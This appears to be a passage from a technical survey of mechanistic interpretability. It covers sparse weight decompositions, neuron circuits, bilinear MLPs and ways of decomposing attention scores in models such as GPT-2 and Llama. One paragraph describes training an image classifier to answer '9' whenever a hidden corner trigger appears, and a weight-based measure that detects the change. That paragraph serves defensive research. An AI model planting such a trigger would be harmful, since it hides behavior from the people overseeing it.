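Errors build up when SWD replaces every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small. With about a third as many nonzero entries as the original, the resulting model had a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero values, without moving any zeros, lowered it to 3.44. The researchers also trained a weight-sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, and its loss was 3.45. SWD used 20.6 million tokens in total, while the weight-sparse model used 2.88 billion.

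The paper shows the dense model's loss only as a line on a graph. In public measurements on the same collection of educational web pages, GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3, so the fine-tuned version's loss is fairly close but noticeably worse.

The token counts make SWD look more efficient than it is because they leave out GPT-2's own training, which SWD builds on. The weight-sparse model was also only 58% of the way through its planned training. And a model with a third of its weights is far less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest models. Still, the result shows that someone with a dense model can make it moderately sparse with little further training. It is less clear whether the sparse model still works the same way as the dense one, because the fine-tuning trains it to predict the next token, not to match GPT-2.

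The two models' circuits were about equally good on the year and pronoun tasks. SWD's looked clearly better on the name and documentation tasks, where removing the weight-sparse model's circuits did almost no harm. However, the weight-sparse model's circuits could contain only MLP neurons, while SWD also has units in the attention matrices. The comparison is probably weak evidence for the name task, because the known circuit for that task consists mostly of attention heads.

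### Whether the units are readable

SWD's units are only relatively sparse, and each still has too many edges for anyone to understand it by going through them. When the decomposition has half as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, the solver's settings imply that an average unit in GPT-2's MLP output matrix reads from 1,344 of the 3,072 neurons and writes to 192 of the 768 entries of the residual stream.

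Another problem with the write edges is that individual entries of the residual stream have no special meaning. Rotating the stream and adjusting the surrounding matrices to compensate would leave the model's behavior essentially unchanged, but a unit that wrote to 192 entries would then write to nearly all of them. The sparsity of the write edges therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. The read edges in this matrix are less affected because they start at neurons.

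The evidence that people can name the units is weak. In a circuit for the year task, Yan and colleagues highlighted six units, the two highest-ranked in each of three layers. A language model labelled each one from the 20 passages on which it was most active. Four of the labels involved numbers, quantities or measurements, which fits the task, and the other two were punctuation and species names. But the passages came from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and nearly all the published excerpts are about lobsters, including their lengths and the years biologists named them. Because this text contains so many numbers, the four number-related labels are weaker evidence than they seem.

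A single unit can at least guide an edit. After "The opposite of up is", changing one unit's output raised the logit for "down" relative to "left" by 0.22, with smaller side effects than LoRA at a similar strength. An edit based directly on that prompt's activation worked even better. This is a modest demonstration because the logit for "down" was already 3.26 higher before the edit, and the researchers found the unit by screening several prompts.

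They also warn against treating the units as independent or as having one meaning each. Units in an MLP's output matrix mostly made uncorrelated contributions, but units in its input matrix interact through the nonlinearity. Among 128 of the strongest units, the interaction between two units was typically about 9% as large as their separate effects, and at most 22%. The factoring also isn't unique, since a different text sample, starting point or sparsity level could give different units. VPD similarly finds different subcomponents from different random starts.

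### How many inputs a neuron needs

Neurons are a more natural place to end a connection, and the model already has them. In July 2026, Knittel and Pfister measured how many earlier components a neuron depends on. The number that enters its nonlinearity is a sum of contributions from the embeddings, every earlier neuron and every earlier attention channel. If the neuron reads direction w, and component s writes direction uₛ with activation cₛ, the contribution is cₛ(w · uₛ)/Z, where Z is the normalization divisor. They rank the components by how much this contribution varies across text:

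relevance = (w · uₛ)² × Var(cₛ/Z)

A component with a large but constant contribution ranks low, because its average can replace it. The ranking requires no training, only the weights and activation statistics.

They then kept the top-ranked components, along with the embeddings, and fixed the rest at their averages. In four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 5% of the components were usually enough to tell when a neuron was active. In most layers, more than 90% of the time, a token on which the neuron really was active got a higher value than one on which it wasn't.

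For a neuron in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, even 10% means about 3,100 inputs. Most of these are inactive on any one token. The results hardly changed when the researchers also silenced all but the most active 5% of neurons in each earlier layer, so perhaps one or two hundred inputs matter at a time. But as with SAE features, a general description of the neuron has to cover all 3,100.

A harder test applied these restrictions to every MLP at once, which lets errors spread through the model. Removing the least relevant quarter of each neuron's inputs barely affected the predictions, while removing a random quarter made them noticeably worse. Choosing inputs separately for each neuron was clearly better than using one list for all neurons, until the share of inputs kept fell to 5–10% in the smaller GPT-2 models, about 15% in the larger ones and 15–25% in Qwen. Qwen, the one newer model, therefore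 seems to have denser connections, although its gated MLPs also made the test harsher.

These results make reading the dense weights seem less hopeless, but they show only that the chosen inputs are sufficient. Knittel and Pfister didn't test whether those inputs are necessary or try to interpret any of the connections.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues found that circuits of neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B are about as compact as circuits of SAE features. This result depends partly on how they estimated each neuron's effect. With the method most earlier work used, neurons still did somewhat worse than SAE features.

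The RelP method closed the gap. It computes gradients in a version of the model that holds constant the attention patterns, normalization divisors and part of each gate, much like the local replacement models behind attribution graphs. Because the neurons are the model's own, RelP needs no error nodes or substitute network, and in that sense neurons are more faithful than learned features.

The connections in a circuit are much less sparse than its neurons. The researchers started with the 1,000 most important neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible edges between them. A circuit needed about 100,000 of these edges to reach just over 80% faithfulness on the simple task of choosing between "is" and "are".

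A second study asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the top answer for five of the six groups. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

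These experiments on the full model are good evidence that some neurons have a clear role. They are weaker evidence that the circuit explains the answer, because the researchers left more than 200 of the neurons out of their explanation, removed 12 others by hand before tracing the circuits, and chose a suitable strength for each group. The agreement circuits also rely on mean ablation, which has the problems Drori found in pruned models. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

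### MLPs whose interactions can be read exactly

Whichever units one chooses, an ordinary MLP's nonlinearity makes the strength of a connection depend on the rest of the text. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid this by changing the MLP. A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP without the nonlinear function in its gate:

MLP(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

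Each neuron just multiplies two dot products, (w · x)(v · x). Along any output direction, the result is a sum over pairs of inputs:

Σⱼₖ Qⱼₖxⱼxₖ

The table Q is computed directly from the weights and is the same for every text. With SAEs before and after the MLP, a similar table gives the score of each output feature as a weighted sum of products of input features. This is exact except for what the SAEs fail to reconstruct, whereas a Jacobian describes only small changes around one input.

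A neuron that computes x₁x₂ shows how to read such a table. Its output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when either is off, so it works as an AND gate. Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are equal, one can split the weight evenly, which gives Q the rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). A symmetric table like this always breaks down into perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, that don't interact with each other. Here they are the sum and the difference of the inputs:

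x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If only x₁ is on, the two terms cancel. If both are on, only the positive term remains.

Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on children's stories. One output feature is active on negation words such as "not" and "never", and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Its strongest interactions pair features for negation with features that make negative words more likely, and neither kind has much effect alone. The table has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66, whose contributions cancel unless both kinds of feature are present. An approximation from the two corresponding eigenvectors correlated with the feature's real activity at 0.66. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit.

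An exact table can still be far too long to read. With 32,000 input features and 32,000 output features, there are about 33 trillion combinations of one output and two inputs. A few eigenvectors may capture most of what matters. In three bilinear models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 with most output features when those features were active.

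That figure depends heavily on the SAE. Training an SAE 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, but lowered the reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. So the apparent simplicity of the interactions depends on choosing the right features, and in deep models those features still come from a separately trained dictionary. The eigenvectors may also be hard to interpret when many of them matter, because they are perpendicular to each other and real concepts need not be.

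Bilinear MLPs are useful only if people are willing to build models with them, and the loss in performance seems small. In tests on children's stories, a standard gated MLP reached the same loss with 6% less training data, but the two performed almost equally well for the same training time. Logan Riggs trained language models with 500 million parameters in which attention was bilinear too. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026) reports that these models needed about 4% more data to match the usual design, though Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better.

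An existing model can also be converted. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the gate's nonlinearity from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on 400 million more tokens. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than with the same extra training and no conversion. As with other methods that retrain a model, the connections found afterwards are those of the new model rather than the original.

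Few researchers have pursued this approach. An August 2026 survey, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, counts only three substantive works that interpret models through tensors, which are tables with any number of dimensions. A more recent use of bilinear models is to check whether two networks compute the same function. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that is computed from the weights alone and equals 1 only if the two functions are identical up to a positive scale factor.

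They tested it on an image model that reads house numbers. During further training, they taught the model to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. The model's outputs on normal images barely changed, but the weight-based measure detected a change and traced it mainly to the output for 9. The measure doesn't require knowing the trigger, so it could help people find hidden behavior. It is much better at detecting that a function has changed than at identifying the parts responsible. It also doesn't apply to most leading models, because their nonlinearities rule out this kind of algebra.

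## Sparse accounts of attention

An attention score, like the output of a bilinear MLP, is a weighted sum of products of inputs, and researchers can compute the weights exactly. Attention is still harder to explain than an MLP. The two inputs in each product come from different token positions, so neither token alone explains why a head attends where it does. The softmax then normalizes the scores across positions, so a token can lose attention because another token's score went up. One head can also have several behaviors, and several heads can share the same behavior.

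Most methods for building circuits from features, including attribution graphs, copy the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them, as *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out.

### Scores as sums over pairs

To score an earlier position s from the current position t, a head turns the residual stream vector at t into a query and the one at s into a key. It then takes their dot product:

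score(t, s) = (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_s) = x_tᵀ W_QK x_s

Here W_QK = W_QᵀW_K combines the head's query and key matrices. The head divides each score by a constant, and the softmax turns the results into attention weights:

A(t, s) = exp(score(t, s)) / Σ exp(score(t, s′))

The sum covers the current position and all earlier ones.

Suppose an SAE writes x_t as a sum of features with values aᵢ and directions dᵢ, and x_s as a sum with values bⱼ and directions dⱼ. Multiplying out gives

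score(t, s) = Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ)

plus terms for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. The factor in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is a virtual weight between a feature at one position and a feature at another. With 32 features active at each position, a score has 1,024 of these terms.

The same expansion works for parts of the weights. If W_Q is a sum of parts that read v_c and write u_c, and W_K is a sum of parts that read v′_k and write u′_k, then

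score(t, s) = Σ_ck (v_c · x_t)(u_c · u′_k)(v′_k · x_s)

Each term is the product of a query part's value at the current token, a fixed interaction, and a key part's value at the earlier token.

Take a made-up head with two query parts, one active on every token and one active on "is". It also has two key parts, one for punctuation and one for "it". Their interactions are

| | punctuation key | "it" key |
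|---|---|---|
| general query | 1 | 0 |
| "is" query | −0.5 | 1.5 |

In the text ", it is", suppose that the general and "is" query parts have values of 1 and 2 at "is". The punctuation key has a value of 2 at the comma, the "it" key has a value of 1 at "it", and both are 0 everywhere else. Leaving out the constant divisor, the scores are

- comma: (1 × 1 × 2) + (2 × −0.5 × 2) = 0
- "it": (1 × 0 × 1) + (2 × 1.5 × 1) = 3
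- "is": 0

The softmax gives "it" a weight of e³/(e³ + 2), or about 91%, and the other two tokens about 4.5% each. If the last word were "fell", with the "is" query at 0, the scores would be 2, 0 and 0, and the comma would get 79% of the attention.

Because tokens compete for attention, the negative interaction increases the attention on "it" but does not change that token's score. Without the interaction, the comma would score 2, and the attention on "it" would fall from 91% to 71%. A list of the pairs behind the score of "it" would omit this interaction. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, use a relative score, which subtracts the average score of the other positions. The negative interaction raises the relative score of "it" from 2 to 3.

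What the head then adds to the current position is simpler:

output(t) = Σ_s A(t, s) W_O W_V x_s

The value matrix W_V picks out what to copy, and the output matrix W_O writes it to the residual stream. Researchers call this the OV circuit and the scoring step the QK circuit. A feature at s with value bⱼ adds

A(t, s) × bⱼ × (e · W_O W_V dⱼ)

to the score of a later feature that reads direction e. If the attention weight is 0.91, the feature has a value of 2 and the factor in brackets is 0.5, this comes to 0.91. W_V and W_O can also be split into parts, which again gives a sum over pairs. Once the attention weights are fixed, everything here is linear.

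### Singular vectors

A thousand terms per score is too many to read, and singular value decomposition gives a shorter sum. It writes W_QK as Σ σₖuₖvₖᵀ, so that

score(t, s) = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · x_t)(vₖ · x_s)

Each query direction now interacts with just one key direction. In GPT-2 small, where queries and keys have 64 numbers each, an attention score has about 64 terms, and finding them requires no training. *Talking Heads* (2024) had already shown that single terms can act as channels between heads, and that changing the signal in one channel could control which name a later head avoided attending to.

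In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) chose the terms automatically. They set aside the largest group of terms whose sum is zero or less and treated the rest as the signal. When a head gave most of its attention to one token, the signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often just two or three. A head that attends to the previous token relied mainly on one term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, which makes sense because it has to compare whole tokens.

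They then looked for the earlier heads that write these signals, using prompts that GPT-2 should complete with the correct one of two names. About half of the heads on the most frequent paths were in the known circuit for this task (a precision of 0.52), and these paths included 69% of the circuit's heads. Removing the signal on a single path usually made the model worse at the task and strengthening it made the model better, although these edits barely changed the residual stream.

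The rule for picking terms could make a score look sparse by chance, because random positive and negative terms cancel. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) controlled for this in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They measured sparsity without the cancellation rule in heads from Pythia-160M, then randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values. The rotated versions were much less sparse, so the sparsity depends on the directions of the singular vectors.

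The same work gives a reason to expect this. The researchers added an attention head to the toy model of superposition and trained it to attend when one feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. After training, the head's matrix had one large term, whose two directions lined up with the two features. They also proved that this must happen if the features are spread evenly through the space.

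A head's singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, but features in superposition are not, which makes it hard for the two to align. In the toy model, training moved the features that the head used until they were nearly perpendicular. When a head used more features than it had dimensions, some of them shared singular vectors. Nobody knows how often this happens in real models, where the evidence for alignment is still indirect.

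*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) updates the tracing method to also account for competition between tokens. The new version removes signals one at a time and recomputes the softmax, stopping when the attention on the chosen token falls below a threshold. Earlier versions used a linear approximation, which let in many irrelevant signals. On the name task in Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges.

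These edges are only partly readable. A language model wrote a description of each signal, and a judge checked whether the description fit texts where the signal was strong better than it fit random texts. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The largest model did worst, which is discouraging.

The circuits also varied within each task, more than a single diagram would show. In GPT-2, they depended on the order of the names. When the researchers translated the prompts into other languages, the model reused many of the same components but often sent different signals between them.

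If researchers already know which feature they want to find, they can look for it directly. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compare keys that match the query on one property, such as a category of object, with keys that don't:

ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

Here q is the query and k is the key. Anything unrelated to the property averages out, and the main singular vectors of ΔC show where the head represents the property. The method worked for categories in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, and it also shows how much of a score the known features leave unexplained. However, it can find only properties that someone thought to test, and it gave wrong answers in a toy model when two properties had to share too few dimensions.

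### Pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues use the expansion in SAE features to fill the gap in attribution graphs. They list the feature pairs that contribute most to a score and use the OV formula to find which heads carry each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they train an SAE at every layer and connect only features in neighboring layers. The drawback is that edges through an MLP are no longer linear.

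This explains part of the multiple-choice example that attribution graphs couldn't. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses 1945 as the year World War II ended, the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. They favor tokens with these features in any context, and more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. Moving the features to another option could change the model's choice. It is still unclear how the model determines that 1945 is correct, because much of that computation passes through error nodes.

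When the model is asked whether bananas are a certain color, one group of heads attends from the color to "banana" if the two match, and another group does so if they don't. Which group attends depends on the pair, not on either word alone. When the question was about yellow, replacing the "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model doesn't seem to use the method the researchers had expected, which was to work out the right color and then compare it with the one in the question.

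Researchers can read too much into a few examples. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe an attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three unrelated behaviors. It links newlines, joins the pieces of long words, and connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs for individual years suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

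Sometimes the token that receives the attention isn't informative. In a text about Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had placed features for Zambia at the "a", and the later head seems to respond to places that don't belong together. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. This would be very hard to work out from the attention pattern alone.

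Kamath and colleagues' method takes the features as given and lists the largest terms, which doesn't make the feature pairs sparse. They mention earlier work that trained SAEs with a penalized mask on query-key pairs, which is close to what Drori did for virtual weights. Their method calculates scores for every position, but someone has to look through them by hand to see how positions compete for attention. Luger and colleagues likewise say that examining one pair of tokens at a time would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B".

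### Substitute attention layers

Another approach replaces the attention layer with a sparse substitute, as a transcoder does for an MLP. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call theirs Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention. It has thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction w and writes one direction o. The value of head h at position t is

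z_h(t) = Σ_s A_h(t, s)(w_h · x_s)

Lorsa keeps the K heads with the largest values z_h and sums their outputs, z_h o_h. Training minimizes the squared difference between this sum and the real layer's output. For Llama 3.1 8B, Lorsa replaces the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000 small ones, of which 128 are active on each token.

Many of these heads have narrow, recognizable functions. When Llama adds 36 and 62, three heads carry information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and a third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. A language model could explain Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M about as well as it could explain SAE features.

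Lorsa's attention patterns are learned, so they could differ from the original model's even when the outputs match. Its queries and keys keep their full size because performance dropped when He and colleagues made them smaller. Groups of heads share queries and keys to save parameters, so Llama's 32,000 small heads have only 256 separate QK circuits per layer. It is therefore doubtful that each head can be understood independently. Most of the heads were also inactive.

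Because each Lorsa head writes to only one direction, Lorsa also splits up behaviors that might be better kept whole. Copying an earlier word is arguably one operation, but Lorsa has separate copying heads for "you", last names and abbreviations. Luger and colleagues make the same criticism of SAEs trained on attention outputs and of multi-token transcoders, which combine the original heads' attention patterns instead of learning new ones, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread. A single head can write to many directions, so a readable unit of attention may need more than one direction.

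### Making attention sparse after training

Another approach changes the model so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* adds a gate between every pair of positions. The gate is more likely to open when the dot product of the query and key is larger, and a closed gate stops the head from copying anything between those positions. Further training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the cross-entropy loss below a target.

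GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its possible attention edges, with a loss of about 3.50 instead of 3.48. OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for simple tasks needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer edges between components.

Some of this reduction probably comes from removing attention that served no purpose. Softmax weights have to add up to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to normally attends to the first token. Gates allow it to attend to nothing instead. The useful attention may therefore have been fairly sparse before the gates were added.

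*Understanding AI from the Inside* identifies the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation. When the goal is to explain an existing model, a more serious problem is that fine-tuning changes its circuits. Sparse attention leaves fewer heads and tokens to examine, but explaining why a gate opened still requires examining the QK circuit.

### What VPD found in attention

VPD treats attention matrices the same way as MLP matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues examined the second attention layer of their four-layer model in detail. The model stores the query weights of all heads in a layer as one matrix. VPD decomposes this matrix as a whole, so one query part can act in several heads, and most parts had some weight in every head.

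The model also rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions in the text. The interaction between two parts therefore becomes

u_cᵀ R_τ u′_k

where R_τ is the rotation for two tokens that are τ positions apart. A pair can interact strongly when its tokens are close together and weakly when they are far apart.

The clearest behavior is attention to the tokens just before the current one. One query part and one key part produce it, and their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. Ablating the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query part had no noticeable effect. Removing only this pair's contribution from the attention scores also destroyed the attention to recent tokens.

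The heads involved seem to copy different information. Their OV circuits read from parts of the residual stream that overlap about as much as expected by chance, or slightly less. Using several heads may let the model copy more information than a single head could, though the researchers consider the evidence for this weak.

The same query part also works with a second key part, which is active on punctuation, brackets, newlines and a few common words such as "the" and "and". The model needs this key part on 16% of tokens. The pair directs attention to earlier syntax boundaries, which could help the model close brackets or continue a list. One head can attend to a boundary many tokens earlier, while others stay within a short range. Bushnaq and colleagues base this account on the weights and on the pair's contribution in example texts, without a separate ablation.

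The third behavior detects phrases such as "it is" and "there is". Its query part has a high value on linking verbs such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but it usually has an effect only after words such as "it" or "there". In "she is", the query part has a high value but no matching key part is active, so the product is close to zero. Two key parts can match the query part. One responds to "it", and the other responds mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The interactions are strongest in one head, weaker in a second and negligible in the rest.

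This detector sometimes mistakenly makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two key parts also overlap, although in "make it probable" only the one for "it" picks up the phrase. The model usually needs several of the same value parts with both, so the two key parts seem to be involved in copying similar information. The researchers don't know what later layers do with that information.

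The behaviors that account for most of the attention are also the hardest to describe. The general query part, which is involved in at least two behaviors, and the key part for recent tokens both matter on nearly every token, so knowing that they are active is almost uninformative. If this pair added the same amount to every position's score, the softmax would cancel it. The pair has an effect only because its interaction changes with distance, so explaining it requires examining the weights rather than the texts that activate the parts.

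Splitting an attention score into pairs doesn't explain how tokens compete for attention. The researchers can remove a pair and recompute the softmax, but the effect depends on all the other pairs and positions. In the second layer's main previous-token head, about 60% of the attention goes to the previous token, and the three behaviors don't fully account for the rest. The detailed evidence comes from one layer of a small model, and nobody has shown that attention in a large model splits up equally well.

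How much we can learn from these results about behaviors spread over several heads depends on how such a behavior is defined. He and colleagues found that about 25% of Lorsa's heads draw on more than one original head, and VPD's pair for recent tokens clearly acts in several. But Luger and colleagues are looking for a behavior that is hard to understand in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. As of May 2026, they knew of no confirmed case in a real language model. The pair for recent tokens probably doesn't qualify, because attention to the previous token is easy to recognize in one head.
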